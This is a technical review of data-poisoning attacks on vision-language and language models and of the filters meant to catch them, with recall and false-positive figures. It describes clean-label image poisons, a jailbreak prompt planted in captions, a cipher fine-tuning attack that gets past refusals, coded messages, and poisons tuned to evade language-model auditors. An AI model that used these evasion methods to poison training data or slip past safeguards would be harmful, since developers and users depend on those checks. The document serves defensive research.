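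TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ) = 1 − exp(−n·C + o(n)),

where Pⁿ and Qⁿ are the distributions of n posts taken together, and C is a positive number that depends on how much single posts differ. (The term o(n) becomes negligible next to n.) With enough posts the distance approaches 1, however small it was for one post.

A poisoned dataset is a harder case because the developer has no batch of text that comes entirely from the attacker. If poisons make up a share ε of the dataset, a randomly chosen caption has the distribution (1 − ε)·Q + ε·P, whose total variation distance from the clean distribution Q is only ε·TV(P, Q). With 50 poisons among 3,550 pairs, ε is about 0.014.

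That is still enough to notice in the Biden dataset. Without an attack, 3,550 pairs should include about 101 captions about Biden, and if the captions are independent, chance would typically move the count by about 10 in either direction. The poisoned dataset has 150, which is above the expected number by nearly five times the typical variation, even though none of those captions is suspicious. In the dataset of meals, the attacker's captions don't noticeably change the count. The expected number of healthy-food captions is 3,195, the poisoned dataset has 3,200, and chance alone would typically move the count by about 18.

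The Biden calculation makes detection look somewhat easier than it is. It requires a reliable estimate of how common each topic should be, which few developers have for web data. It also assumes that captions are independent. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* objects to the same assumption in Chakraborty and colleagues' work, because sentences in one document are often related. Captions have a similar problem, since one news site's coverage of an election could add 50 unpoisoned pictures of Biden in a week.

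A developer also can't tell from an unusual count which captions to remove. The 50 poisons are as hard to separate from the 100 clean pairs as before, so a developer who acts on the text alone must remove two clean pairs for each poison. The count can still narrow the search, since inspecting the images of 150 pairs takes much less work than inspecting 3,550.

Li and colleagues' analysis of training gives a more general reason to expect traces in the collection. Poisons that reinforce one another must have something in common, and an attacker can't remove it without weakening the attack. Part of this shared pattern may be in the images, and it need not be a repeated phrase. Shadowcast's captions do differ from clean ones as a group, but in the opposite direction from what Li and colleagues' text-density score flags.

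When the attacker leaves the text unchanged, as in VIBMA and CBV, no analysis of the text can show whether an attack took place. Such an attack requires the ability to replace images in someone else's dataset or to publish the dataset.

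## What perplexity filters, toxicity classifiers and language-model auditors read

Total variation distance limits how well any text filter can perform, and a real filter may do much worse. How much worse depends on what the filter computes from a caption such as "Joe Biden, in a suit and tie, speaks from a podium", which could belong to a clean photograph or to a Shadowcast poison. Researchers looking for poisons in training text have mostly tried perplexity filters, toxicity classifiers and language-model auditors.

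The experiments below all test attacks in text, namely hidden advertisements, altered reasoning, jailbreak prompts and coded messages. The results therefore show which kinds of text these filters can detect. None of the experiments tests an image poison, whose caption gives a filter even less to find.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter needs a text and a language model, which is usually not the model in training. The language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. For a text x of L tokens, the perplexity is

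PPL(x) = exp( −(1/L) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ).

A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. The developer picks a threshold and removes every text whose perplexity exceeds it.

Here is the calculation for the Biden caption, with made-up probabilities. For simplicity, each word is one token and the punctuation is left out.

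| Joe | Biden | in | a | suit | and | tie | speaks | from | a | podium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/512 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

"Joe" is the least likely word, because a caption can begin with almost anything. After "Joe", "Biden" is easy to predict. The eleven probabilities multiply to 1/2³³, so the perplexity is (2³³)^(1/11) = 2³ = 8.

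If the last word were "fulfil", with a probability of 1/16,384, instead of "podium", the product of the probabilities would be 1/2⁴⁴ and the perplexity would double from 8 to 16. In a caption ten times as long and otherwise just as predictable, the same word would raise the perplexity only to about 8.6, because the formula averages over all the tokens.

The caption scores 8 whatever picture it is paired with.

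A perplexity filter's value as a defence depends on poisons being less predictable than ordinary text, and some are. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) wanted to let the owner of a text dataset prove that someone had trained a model on it. They chose a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and searched for other texts whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the gradient from the secret pair. (VIBMA, the attack on mobile agents, matches gradients in a similar way.) A model trained on those texts learns to give the secret response even though the secret pair never appears in the training data. Poisons making up less than 0.005% of the training tokens were enough.

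The poisons are gibberish. One includes the words "famous of Climate article discusses, fulfil to a better the way". A quality classifier from NVIDIA rated all of them low quality, and Bouaziz and colleagues concluded that either this classifier or a perplexity filter would easily remove them. They give no scores for clean text, so the false-positive rate is unknown, but probably little ordinary prose reads like this.

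An attacker can slightly change every colour value in a photograph and leave it looking the same. The smallest possible change to a sentence replaces one token with another, so optimising the sentence through a few hundred such changes turns it into nonsense. Shadowcast optimises only the pixels, so its captions should be about as fluent as any other machine-written text.

Perplexity also stops being useful when attackers have a language model write their poisoned text. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, planted advertisements for a fictional shop called Gibble in summaries of product reviews. A "teacher" model trained on the summaries, and a smaller "student" model then trained on the teacher's answers. With 25 poisoned examples, 0.25% of the teacher's training data, the student gave biased answers 76.9%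 of the time on the attacker's chosen task.

The poisoned responses had an average perplexity of 7.8, measured with the language model Gemma 2 27B, while the benign responses averaged 14.1. A filter that removes the least predictable text would therefore tend to remove benign responses first.

A developer could reverse the filter and remove unusually predictable text. The two averages don't show how much the groups' scores overlap, so they aren't enough to judge how well this would work. The benign responses also came from elsewhere in the training set, so part of the gap may reflect a difference between tasks. And the reversed filter would delete a lot of the clear, well-formed writing that most developers are trying to collect.

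The closest thing in text to a clean-label image poison is the attack in *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026), which altered datasets that teach models to reason step by step. The attack left each question and its correct answer alone and changed only the reasoning in between. One experiment added advice about a particular VPN service to the reasoning for organic chemistry problems. After training on 1,000 examples, 10 of them poisoned, the model recommended that service in 69% of its answers to questions about online privacy. The attacker did not need to find questions on that subject in the training data.

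In one test, a perplexity filter scored 100 poisons and 100 clean examples. A threshold that removed 15% of the poisons also removed 18% of the clean examples. Removing 15% of the data at random would, on average, catch as many poisons and lose slightly fewer clean examples.

*PoisonedParrot* (Panaitescu-Liess, Pathmanathan et al., 2025) reports a similar result for another kind of fluent poison. The attacker wants a model to reproduce a copyrighted passage that it never trained on. The attacker uses a language model to write many short paragraphs, each containing a few consecutive words of the passage, and a model trained on these paragraphs pieces the passage together. Any perplexity threshold that removed most of the poisons also removed most of the clean samples.

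A check for repeated phrases, which they call ParrotTrap, worked better. It splits every sample into overlapping three-word sequences and scores each sample by the largest number x such that at least x of its sequences each appear in at least x other samples. The score is similar to the h-index, which measures how often a scientist's papers are cited. When the copied fragments were five to seven words long, ParrotTrap could remove over 85% of the poisons while losing less than 20% of the clean samples. It did much worse on shorter fragments.

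ParrotTrap is a corpus-level check that works because the attacker it targets has to repeat the same phrases across many poisons, which a Shadowcast attacker doesn't have to do. All the Trump-to-Biden captions contain "Joe Biden", but even if the check used two-word sequences, the name would count as one shared sequence whether it appeared in 10 captions or 150. Stock phrases such as "suit and tie" would raise the scores of clean captions just as much.

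### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier also takes only text. It is typically a small language model that developers have trained on passages that people labelled as hateful or acceptable. It reduces a passage to a single number z and converts z to a probability:

p(toxic) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

With hypothetical values, an insult might get z = 3, which gives a probability of about 95%, and the Biden caption might get z = −6, which gives about 0.2%. Developers use these classifiers to keep slurs, threats and harassment out of training data, and the Biden caption contains none of these. Neither does a caption that praises a plate of vegetables for its vitamins, although a Shadowcast attack uses it to make a model recommend hamburgers.

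The Gibble advertisements are just as polite. Chaudhari and colleagues ran three detectors of offensive or biased language on the poisoned responses and clean responses to the same requests. A hate-speech classifier scored both groups at 0%. Honest, which uses lists of hateful words to find hurtful sentence completions, scored the poisoned responses at 0.008 and the clean ones at 0.006.

The third detector, Regard, measures how positive or negative the language about a social group is. It rated 61.4% of the clean responses as negative, but only 32.9% of the poisoned ones. A filter that removed every negative response would therefore catch about a third of the poisons and lose more than 60% of the clean responses. Clean responses were probably rated negative more often because an honest summary of an angry review sounds angry, while a poisoned summary adds a helpful suggestion about where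 to shop.

A fairer test of this type of filter needs poisons with openly harmful text. *ImgTrojan* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides something close to that. Its attack on VLMs is almost the reverse of Shadowcast, because it changes the captions and leaves the pictures unaltered. In a training set of 9,198 images with detailed descriptions, the attack replaced some descriptions with a jailbreak prompt, a text that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. LLaVA-1.5 then learned to produce the prompt when asked to describe one of those images.

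An attacker shows the trained model a poisoned image, asks for a description, and then asks a harmful question. In describing the image, the model writes the jailbreak prompt into the conversation, so the attacker never has to type it. With 92 poisoned images and the more effective of two prompts, the model gave harmful answers to 83.5% of the questions. With a single poisoned image, it did so for 60%, against 8.8% for a model trained on clean data. ChatGPT classified which answers were harmful. With Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, the rates were 44.6% and 80%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but one poisoned image was enough for the attack to work by either measure.

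Anyone reading one of these descriptions would see at once that it had nothing to do with the picture. An automatic filter can still have trouble, because a jailbreak prompt may contain no offensive words. One of the two prompts asks for a "hypothetical response" to be rewritten in great detail from a character's point of view, which could pass for a creative-writing exercise.

Tao and colleagues screened the poisons with a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response, and treated low scores as a sign of toxicity. The clean descriptions scored between −2.55 and 7.73. Poisons with the creative-writing prompt scored between −2.96 and 1.54, and those with the other prompt, which tells the model to play its own opposite, scored between −4.10 and 0.11. A threshold at −2.55 would keep all the clean data but let through every poison that scored higher. A threshold just above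 1.54 would catch all the poisons but also remove any clean descriptions that scored below it. There may be few of these, but the number can't be determined from only the highest and lowest scores in each group.

The poisons that the reward model partly missed in this test were also much weaker than those in the main experiment. Tao and colleagues had put the image's original description after the jailbreak prompt, so each text was partly genuine. With the more effective prompt, this lowered the attack's success rate from 83.5% to 17.1%. About 78% of these mixed texts also passed the usual threshold of 0.3 on a CLIP matching score.

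Tao and colleagues argue that even a very good filter would not be safe enough. If it catches each poison with a probability of 99%, and independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 poisons gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and ImgTrojan needs only one. This argument doesn't carry over to Shadowcast, which needs dozens of poisons. A filter with 99% recall would leave an average of half a poison out of 50, and the attack would almost certainly fail. The trouble is that nobody has a text-side filter with anything like that recall at a tolerable false-positive rate.

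### Language-model auditors

A language-model auditor takes the text of a training example and a set of written instructions, and usually outputs a rating, such as a number from 1 to 10. It looks for whatever the instructions describe, such as bias, faulty reasoning, hidden messages or breaches of privacy, whereas a perplexity filter measures only predictability.

This makes auditors much more flexible than the other filters, but it doesn't give them more information. An auditor asked to rate the Biden caption for political bias should give it the lowest bias score. If asked to check whether the caption is true, it can establish only that Biden wears suits and speaks from podiums.

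Developers seldom know what attack to describe in a language-model auditor's instructions. For the Gibble advertisements, Chaudhari and colleagues had Qwen2-32B rate examples for bias in general, from 1 to 10. The poisoned summaries got low scores, and the spread of their scores was indistinguishable from that of clean examples from five other tasks.

Chaudhari and colleagues suggest giving the auditor detailed rules for each task instead. A rule that a review summary must not recommend other products would expose the advertisements without anyone knowing about Gibble. A similar rule for captions, such as "describe only what the picture shows", might flag a Shadowcast caption that lists the amino acids in a salad. But the auditor would have no reason to flag "Joe Biden, in a suit and tie, speaks from a podium", because that caption follows the rule.

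To detect the altered reasoning in *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how consistent each chain of reasoning was. At a false-positive rate of 2%, it caught 4% of the poisons. At 14%, it caught 41% of the poisons in which the planted reasoning was joined to the original, but only 18% of those in which a language model had blended the two, barely better than the 14% expected by chance. The blended poisons were at least as effective in training, so an attacker would have no reason to use the joined ones.

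The 100 poisons in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* were meant instead to make the trained model reveal questions that other people had contributed to the dataset. Many pair a request for a question on some topic, such as matrices, with a question on that topic. A language-model judge rated each example on task relevance, responsiveness, safety, privacy and respect for safeguards. It flagged 4.1% of the poisons, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisons. Poisons made up 1.9% of the mixture, so flagging examples at random would have done about as well. These figures imply that the judge also flagged nearly 5% of the clean examples.

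The requests in that attack all follow one template. A person who saw fifty of them together would notice, but the judge rated each example separately, and a request for a practice question is normal on its own.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested the case where the auditor does know the attack. They gave a teacher model a hidden instruction to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and had it answer everyday requests as concisely as possible. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target. The remaining answers look short and dull. One, for example, explains an API as "A software intermediary." Models trained on these answers still tended to pick up the teacher's fondness for the target, even models from a different developer than the teacher's.

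Draganov and colleagues used GPT-5.1-mini as an auditor. Without guidance on what was suspicious about the data, it removed between 0.1% and 1.2% of the poisons, depending on the target. The same procedure removed 7.8% of the examples in a clean dataset. When they gave it the target, the method and examples, it removed between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisons. Some of the examples it flagged in the United Kingdom data were fairly subtle, including a message of sympathy that began "Oh, love, how dreadful" and a list of things people forget to buy for a party that included bin liners.

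Removing those examples made little difference. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 66% of test questions when trained on the remaining Catholicism data, compared with 64% when 10% of the data was deleted at random.

The auditor's low scores are partly a result of how the poisons were made. Draganov and colleagues had run GPT-5.1-mini three times on each answer and discarded any in which it detected even slight warmth toward the target, so the auditor was examining texts that had already passed much the same test. The problem is still realistic, because an attacker can buy access to the same models and test poisons against them.

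The attack also needs far more poisoned data than Shadowcast. In the main experiments, every training example came from the biased teacher. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, the effect depended on the proportion of poisons rather than their number. 2,000 poisons among 5,000 examples worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This result concerns text, so it may not hold for Shadowcast.

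The poisons differed slightly from clean text. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on known examples from the clean dataset and the datasets for four targets, then had it sort new examples into those five groups. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The text therefore contains a trace of the attack, but it is too faint for one short answer to reveal much.

The same auditors do very well when the text contains something definite to find. Without a description of the attack, GPT-5.1-mini removed every example containing the trigger word "BadMagick" from a backdoor dataset, at a false-positive rate of 6%. In another test, where the attack hid coded messages in answers to harmless multiple-choice questions, the stronger GPT-5 was given the codebook and removed all 1,035 coded examples while keeping all 1,035 ordinary ones. The failures on Phantom Transfer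 are therefore hard to blame on a weak model or a careless prompt, since the Biden caption contains no trigger word or code to find.

### Auditors that can question the trained model

An auditor can do better if it has access to more than the dataset. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes such an auditor for companies that let customers fine-tune their language models. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, can read the training examples, query the model before and after fine-tuning, write code and run a test of 330 harmful requests. It then rates the risk of the whole fine-tuning job from 0 to 10.

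Egler and colleagues tested an auditing agent on eight attacks and five harmless jobs, auditing each 20 times. They chose attacks whose individual training examples look harmless and get past ordinary content moderation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the agent detected the attack in 23.1% of audits when it could only read the dataset and in 56.2% when it had all the tools. The 1% rate is rough because it represents one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs.

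One of the attacks shows why it helps to have both the data and the model. The attacker teaches a model a cipher and later uses it to ask for dangerous information, which the model supplies in the same cipher. The model still refuses such requests in plain English. In one audit, the agent worked out the cipher from three training examples, then used it to ask both the original and the fine-tuned model how to make a bomb. The original model could not interpret the question, while the fine-tuned one replied with instructions. An agent that could question the models but not read the dataset would hardly have known to try this, and across all the attacks it detected only 1.4%.

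More tools did not always improve the results. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false positives, the agent detected 6.2% of the attacks with every tool and 18.1% with only the dataset. With more ways to probe a model, it also found real weaknesses in some harmless models, because ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally erode a model's safety training.

These are percentages of entire fine-tuning jobs, so they are not comparable with a filter's recall. A developer can't tell from a high risk score alone which examples to delete.

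Questioning the model also helped against Phantom Transfer. When Draganov and colleagues asked trained models directly about their favourite things, a judge found something odd in every evaluation of the models poisoned with the standard attack, but also in 30% of the evaluations of a clean model. Questioning was much less successful when the planted fondness appeared only in response to a trigger.

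A Shadowcast poison would mislead an agent like this about what to test. The cipher examples contain the cipher, so the agent can learn from them what to ask, but the Trump-to-Biden captions mention only Biden. An agent that followed them up might show the trained model photographs of Biden, which the model would name correctly. To discover the attack, the agent would have to think of showing the model a photograph of Trump, whose name need not appear anywhere in the training text. The test of harmful requests wouldn't help either, because it doesn't check whether the model names the right politician. Egler and colleagues list clean-label backdoors among the attacks that their agent may miss.

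## What filters have scored against these poisons

Xu and colleagues did not test any filter against Shadowcast and leave defences to future work. They expect filters from image classification to be hard to adapt because VLMs take a lot of compute to run, use different loss functions and might lose accuracy. Zhang and colleagues, who strengthened the attack with MP-Nav, also call for defences. None of the papers discussed so far reports running a perplexity filter, a toxicity classifier or a text-only language-model auditor on image poisons with truthful captions. The case that those filters would fail therefore rests on the argument about equal captions and on experiments with poisoned text.

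The closest direct evidence comes from the TraceGuard paper. Li and colleagues made poisons with Shadowcast and MP-Nav, mixed them into the set of image descriptions Xu and colleagues had used, and measured how well several simpler scores and filters detected them. Judging by their percentages, one test had about 100 Shadowcast poisons and the other about 20 MP-Nav poisons, each among 3,439 clean pairs.

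### Two scores that use only the captions

Text density measures how crowded the space around a caption's embedding is. A density filter normally removes the most isolated captions, because a caption unlike any other in the dataset may be an error or planted by an attacker. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of clean captions exceeded it, and text density detected none of the poisons from either attack.

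That is worse than guessing. Removing 5% of the examples at random would catch about five of the 100 Shadowcast poisons, and the chance of missing them all would be

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

With only 20 MP-Nav poisons, random removal would miss them all about 36% of the time, so that result means little by itself. But Li and colleagues found that in both attacks, the median poison looked less suspicious than the median clean caption. The difference in scores was −1.00 times the interquartile range of the clean scores (the width of the range that holds their middle half) for each attack.

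The likely reason is that all the poisons in a set share a subject. A hundred captions about Joe Biden are close neighbours of one another, while a clean caption about a lighthouse may have few close neighbours among 3,439 varied descriptions. By this measure, the poisoned captions are more typical than the clean ones.

So the two groups of captions differ by a fair amount. Li and colleagues also report the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution. In the same units, it was 0.98 for Shadowcast and 1.00 for MP-Nav. A developer could exploit this difference by reversing the filter to remove the most crowded captions. If the clean scores followed a normal distribution, this would catch half of the Shadowcast poisons and remove about 9% of clean captions.

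However, the reversed filter would find clusters of similar captions, which indicate popular subjects, so it would remove any genuine photographs of Biden along with the poisons. A developer would also have no reason to reverse the score in advance. Text density hardly shifted in either direction on the three other attacks that Li and colleagues measured this way.

Phrase frequency also did worse than guessing. This score is based on the phrase in each caption that occurs in the largest share of the dataset, and a larger share makes the caption more suspicious. At the same 5% false-positive rate, it found 2% of the Shadowcast poisons and none of the MP-Nav poisons.

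If all 100 Shadowcast captions contain "Joe Biden", the name appears in about 2.8% of the dataset. That is frequent for a name, but the stock phrases that captions tend to share are much more common. An opening such as "the image shows" could easily appear in a third of a machine-written dataset. The score counts only the most common phrase in each caption, so adding the name doesn't change the score of a caption that also contains stock wording, and a caption with the name but no stock wording still scores low. The median Shadowcast poison scored 1.77 interquartile ranges below the median clean caption. The same measure found every poison from Text-Guided Backdoor, whose trigger is a repeated word.

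Both scores are corpus-level checks, so they use more information than a perplexity filter, which could not detect that the Biden captions are crowded together even if someone reversed the filter to flag low perplexity instead of high.

### Comparing the picture with its caption

The simplest way to bring in the image is a CLIP score, which is the cosine of the angle between a picture's CLIP embedding and its caption's:

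s(x, t) = ⟨f(x), g(t)⟩ / (‖f(x)‖ · ‖g(t)‖),

where f(x) is the image's embedding and g(t) is the caption's. The filter removes the pairs with the lowest scores.

Filtering by CLIP score works very well when an attacker has paired a picture with the wrong text. In Targeted Poisoning, for example, the attacker pairs one picture with many captions about something else, such as bananas. In Li and colleagues' tests, the filter removed all of these poisons and 4.8% of the clean pairs. At similar false-positive rates, it removed none of the Shadowcast or MP-Nav poisons.

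The altered pixels seem to affect the score slightly. Li and colleagues found that the median Shadowcast pair matched less well than the median clean pair, by 0.55 interquartile ranges. But many clean pairs match even less well, perhaps because their captions are vague or leave things out. A threshold that 5% of clean pairs failed caught only 2% of the poisons. If the clean scores followed a normal distribution, catching half of the poisons would mean discarding nearly a quarter of the clean data. About 50 poisons would remain, roughly as many as Xu and colleagues needed.

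A CLIP score reduces the whole comparison to one number, so a more detailed check might do better. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, describe a filter that questions a VLM about each picture. It has three steps:

1. A language model writes questions based on the label. For "airplane", one question is whether the object is designed for flying in the air. The filter adds general requests, such as one for a brief description.
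2. A VLM answers the questions by looking at the picture.
3. The filter compares the answers with the ones the label would lead it to expect. The score is the share that agree, and the filter removes examples that score below a threshold.

Zhu and colleagues tested VDC on training data for image classifiers, where attackers had added triggers to pictures and changed their labels. It caught about 99.9% of the poisons while removing 2.75% of the clean images in one dataset and 1.55% in another. If a picture of a cat is labeled "airplane", a small trigger in the corner doesn't hide the cat, so the VLM's output, that the object isn't built to fly, contradicts the label.

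A Shadowcast caption matches what is visible in its image, so VDC has no comparable contradiction to detect. Questions based on the caption might be whether the man is wearing a suit or standing at a podium, and the correct answer is yes. Even a question about his name has the expected answer unless the pixel changes mislead the VLM that VDC uses. In Li and colleagues' tests, VDC removed 14% of the Shadowcast poisons (14 pairs) and none of the MP-Nav poisons. In each test, it also removed 23.4% of the clean pairs, or about 805.

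Random removal at that rate would have caught about 23 of the Shadowcast poisons. It would have missed all 20 MP-Nav poisons only about once in 200 attempts. The poisons evidently passed more easily than ordinary pairs did, possibly because a model wrote their captions from the pictures, while the dataset's own captions may contain more mistakes.

Some of this failure may come from using VDC on long descriptions when it was built for class labels. A long description contains many details, and the VLM can answer a question about any of them wrongly. VDC should have done far better on Targeted Poisoning, where the text doesn't match the picture, but it removed only 32% of the poisons, along with 31% of the clean pairs. The truthful captions therefore can't fully explain its 14% on Shadowcast.

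A filter has to process the image to catch these poisons, but the results suggest that this is not enough. CLIP score and VDC both test whether an image matches its caption, and the image in a clean-label poison does match.

### Looking for unusual pictures

Another approach compares images with one another and ignores how well each matches its text. The simplest version, image density, is the same measure as text density but uses image embeddings. At a 5% false-positive rate, it found 3% of the Shadowcast poisons and 75% of the MP-Nav poisons.

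Li and colleagues link the high figure to MP-Nav's selection of examples, which concentrates the poisons in one visual neighbourhood. This is a little puzzling, because clustered pictures would normally look less isolated. Perhaps the neighbourhood contains few other pictures, or the altered pixels push the poisons away from natural photographs. Either way, the selection that strengthens the attack also seems to make its images easier to find. Shadowcast pairs its pictures at random, so filters can't use this clue to find its poisons.

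A more elaborate method comes from Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. Li and colleagues call it Detect-CLIP. The developer first trains a CLIP model on the suspect dataset, so that any poisons affect the embeddings, and then scores each picture against a random batch of examples. One of the scores is

SLOF(q) = (1/k) · Σₒ d(q) / d(o),

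where q is the picture, d(q) is the distance from q to its k-th nearest neighbour, and the sum runs over its k nearest neighbours o. If the distance for q is 0.6 and the distance for each of its neighbours is 0.4, the score is 1.5, which means that q lies in a sparser spot than its neighbours do.

Backdoor poisons can stand out on this score because training groups pictures that share a trigger and moves them away from everything else. If only one example in 10,000 is a poison, a batch of 1,024 will rarely contain two. A poison's nearest neighbours in the batch are therefore usually clean pictures, which are far away.

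Huang and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poison scores higher than a randomly chosen clean example. Guessing gives 50%. For a visible patch with changed captions, the AUC was above 99% on a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. For a clean-label version, which adds the patch only to pictures whose captions already name the target, the AUC was 97% with ResNet-50 and 71% with another encoder, ViT-B/16. The clean-label attack succeeded in only 19% of tests on ViT-B/16, compared with 95% on ResNet-50, so the lower AUC may partly reflect a weaker poison. In both versions, every poisoned picture carries the same black-and-white patch, a much plainer signal than Shadowcast's faint changes.

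Detect-CLIP still did better on Shadowcast than the other two filters. The table shows Li and colleagues' results for two attacks with truthful captions and two with mismatched ones. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

| Attack | Caption | CLIP score | VDC | Detect-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast | Truthful | 0% / 5.2% | 14% / 23.4% | 50% / 5.0% |
| MP-Nav | Truthful | 0% / 5.1% | 0% / 23.4% | 10% / 2.7% |
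| Targeted Poisoning | Mismatched | 100% / 4.8% | 32% / 31.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Patch Backdoor | Mismatched | 97.4% / 4.6% | 98.4% / 31.0% | 4.8% / 5.0% |

The filter caught half of the Shadowcast poisons while removing 5% of the clean data, which is ten times better than chance, but it didn't protect the model. When Li and colleagues trained on the filtered data, the attack's success rate was half a percentage point higher than without the filter. The roughly 50 remaining poisons were still enough for the attack to work. If the attacker had started with 50 poisons, catching half would have left 25, and the filter would probably have helped.

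Conversely, filtering by CLIP score appeared to help even though it removed no MP-Nav poisons. The attack's success rate fell by 12.7 points afterward. In a separate test, Li and colleagues removed randomly chosen clean pairs and kept every poison, and the rate fell from 94.3% to 76.0%. With only 20 poisons, the outcome seems to depend a good deal on which clean pairs remain and on chance differences between training runs.

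### How much weight the numbers can bear

All the scores on Shadowcast and MP-Nav come from one paper by Li and colleagues. Its main purpose is to show that TraceGuard, which compares examples across the dataset, outperforms existing filters. Li and colleagues used the original developers' code and recommended settings where they could, but they ran VDC and Detect-CLIP on a kind of data neither was designed for.

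The Detect-CLIP figures are the most doubtful. On Patch Backdoor, Li and colleagues found a recall of 4.8% at a false-positive rate of 5.0%, which is no better than guessing. A detector with that result could have an AUC of at most about 95%, even if it ranked every remaining poison above every remaining clean example, yet Huang and colleagues measured an AUC of 99.9% with ResNet-50. On Targeted Poisoning they measured almost 100%, but in Li and colleagues' run the filter removed nothing.

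Huang and colleagues trained on 2.3 million pairs, while Li and colleagues' version of these two attacks used a dataset of 100,000. This difference may explain part of the gap. The Shadowcast dataset is much smaller still, so Detect-CLIP might catch more than half of the Shadowcast poisons with a larger dataset, though nobody has shown this.

The size of the dataset also affects how many poisons end up in each batch. Poisons make up 2.8% of the data in the Shadowcast test, so a random batch of 1,024 would contain about 29 of them, compared with about six in a batch from the MP-Nav dataset. Detect-CLIP did worse on the MP-Nav dataset, although poisons should be harder to find when there are more of them. With 29 in a batch, a poison's 16 nearest neighbours could all be other poisons, so it would no longer look isolated. Huang and colleagues also report that their method kept working when poisons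 made up as much as 10% of the data.

The MP-Nav percentages are also coarse, because each of the 20 poisons accounts for five percentage points. A filter with a true recall of 14% would still miss all 20 about one time in 20. The zeros for MP-Nav are therefore consistent with a filter that catches an occasional poison, but not with one that catches most of them.

Li and colleagues had to recreate both the attacks and the filters. Their Shadowcast and MP-Nav poisons were strong, so the filters were tested against working attacks. The three filters caught between 7.6% and 12.8% of the CBV poisons, but those poisons had little effect even without a filter, so this low recall is weak evidence of how well the filters would catch effective ones.

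## Inspecting the pixels and how encoders read them

The picture in a Shadowcast poison matches its caption, but its pixels differ from those of an ordinary photograph. A developer can train a detector to find that difference, or clean every picture so that detection is unnecessary. Other checks test whether a picture's embedding changes more than it should when the pixels or the encoder change.

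### Detectors trained on a known alteration

One detector has achieved nearly perfect scores against Nightshade, a free tool that artists use to make their pictures harmful to image generators trained on them without permission. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) describe how Nightshade works in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*. Given an artist's picture of a dog, Nightshade picks an unrelated concept, such as a cat, and uses an image generator to produce a picture of one. It then alters the artist's picture to move its features toward those of the cat picture, while limiting the visible change. A person still sees a dog, and the paired text still says "dog".

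An image generator trained on such pairs starts to connect the word "dog" with the features of cats. Most datasets contain few pictures of any one concept, so a small number of poisons can be enough to create such a false link. About 50 can make the generator SDXL draw a cow when someone asks for a car. The damage can spread to related words, for example from "dog" to "puppy" and "wolf". Shadowcast alters pictures in much the same way, but it targets VLMs, which take pictures as input and produce text, so the error shows up in their answers.

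Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, built a detector to show that AI companies could get around Nightshade and similar tools. Because these tools are public, the researchers could make as many poisoned examples as they needed. The clean and poisoned versions of a picture differ only in the alteration, which a neural network can learn to recover.

The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and builds an output from the compressed version. Most autoencoders rebuild the input picture, but LightShed's produces an estimate of the alteration alone, δ̂. The detector then calculates the entropy of that estimate,

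H(δ̂) = −Σᵥ pᵥ · log₂ pᵥ,

where pᵥ is the share of values in δ̂ that equal v. If every value is zero, the entropy is 0. If four values are equally common, it is 2 bits. A clean picture should produce a nearly blank estimate with low entropy, so LightShed flags pictures whose entropy is above a threshold. It can then subtract δ̂ from a flagged picture to clean it.

LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged none of the clean ones. However, zero false positives in a test doesn't guarantee zero on web data. If a detector raised no false alarms on 1,000 clean pictures, its true false-positive rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 72,000 false alarms in a dataset of 24 million pictures, the size of *FineVision*.

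Foerster and colleagues also report that a single LightShed model can recognise several kinds of alteration. But the University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a PhD student, says the detector identifies "known poisoning techniques", whose characteristics it learns from public examples. Recognising these is much easier than recognising an unpublished method.

Removing an alteration can also be harder than detecting it. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested a version of LightShed trained for Mist, another protection tool. They trained an image generator on cat pictures that LightShed had cleaned and, separately, on cat pictures that had never been protected. The 15 participants preferred the images from the generator trained on unprotected pictures in over 85% of comparisons.

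Martin and colleagues examined why LightShed can learn these alterations. They found that Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool, make changes that follow the content of the picture and have a regular structure, unlike random noise. Some of the network's middle layers respond strongly to this structure. This part of the study used only nine pictures, each in one clean and three altered versions.

A developer could use the same method for Shadowcast, since Xu and colleagues published their code. At 86 seconds per poison, making 10,000 training pairs would take about ten days on one graphics card. The resulting detector would probably work well on poisons made with the same encoder and settings.

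But the detector might do much worse on other poisons. Nightshade users all run the same program, mostly with its recommended settings, whereas a Shadowcast attacker can choose a different encoder or optimisation method and test the finished poisons against any public detector. A network trained to estimate an added pattern may find nothing in images poisoned with CBV, the attack by Guo and colleagues that regenerates part of the picture.

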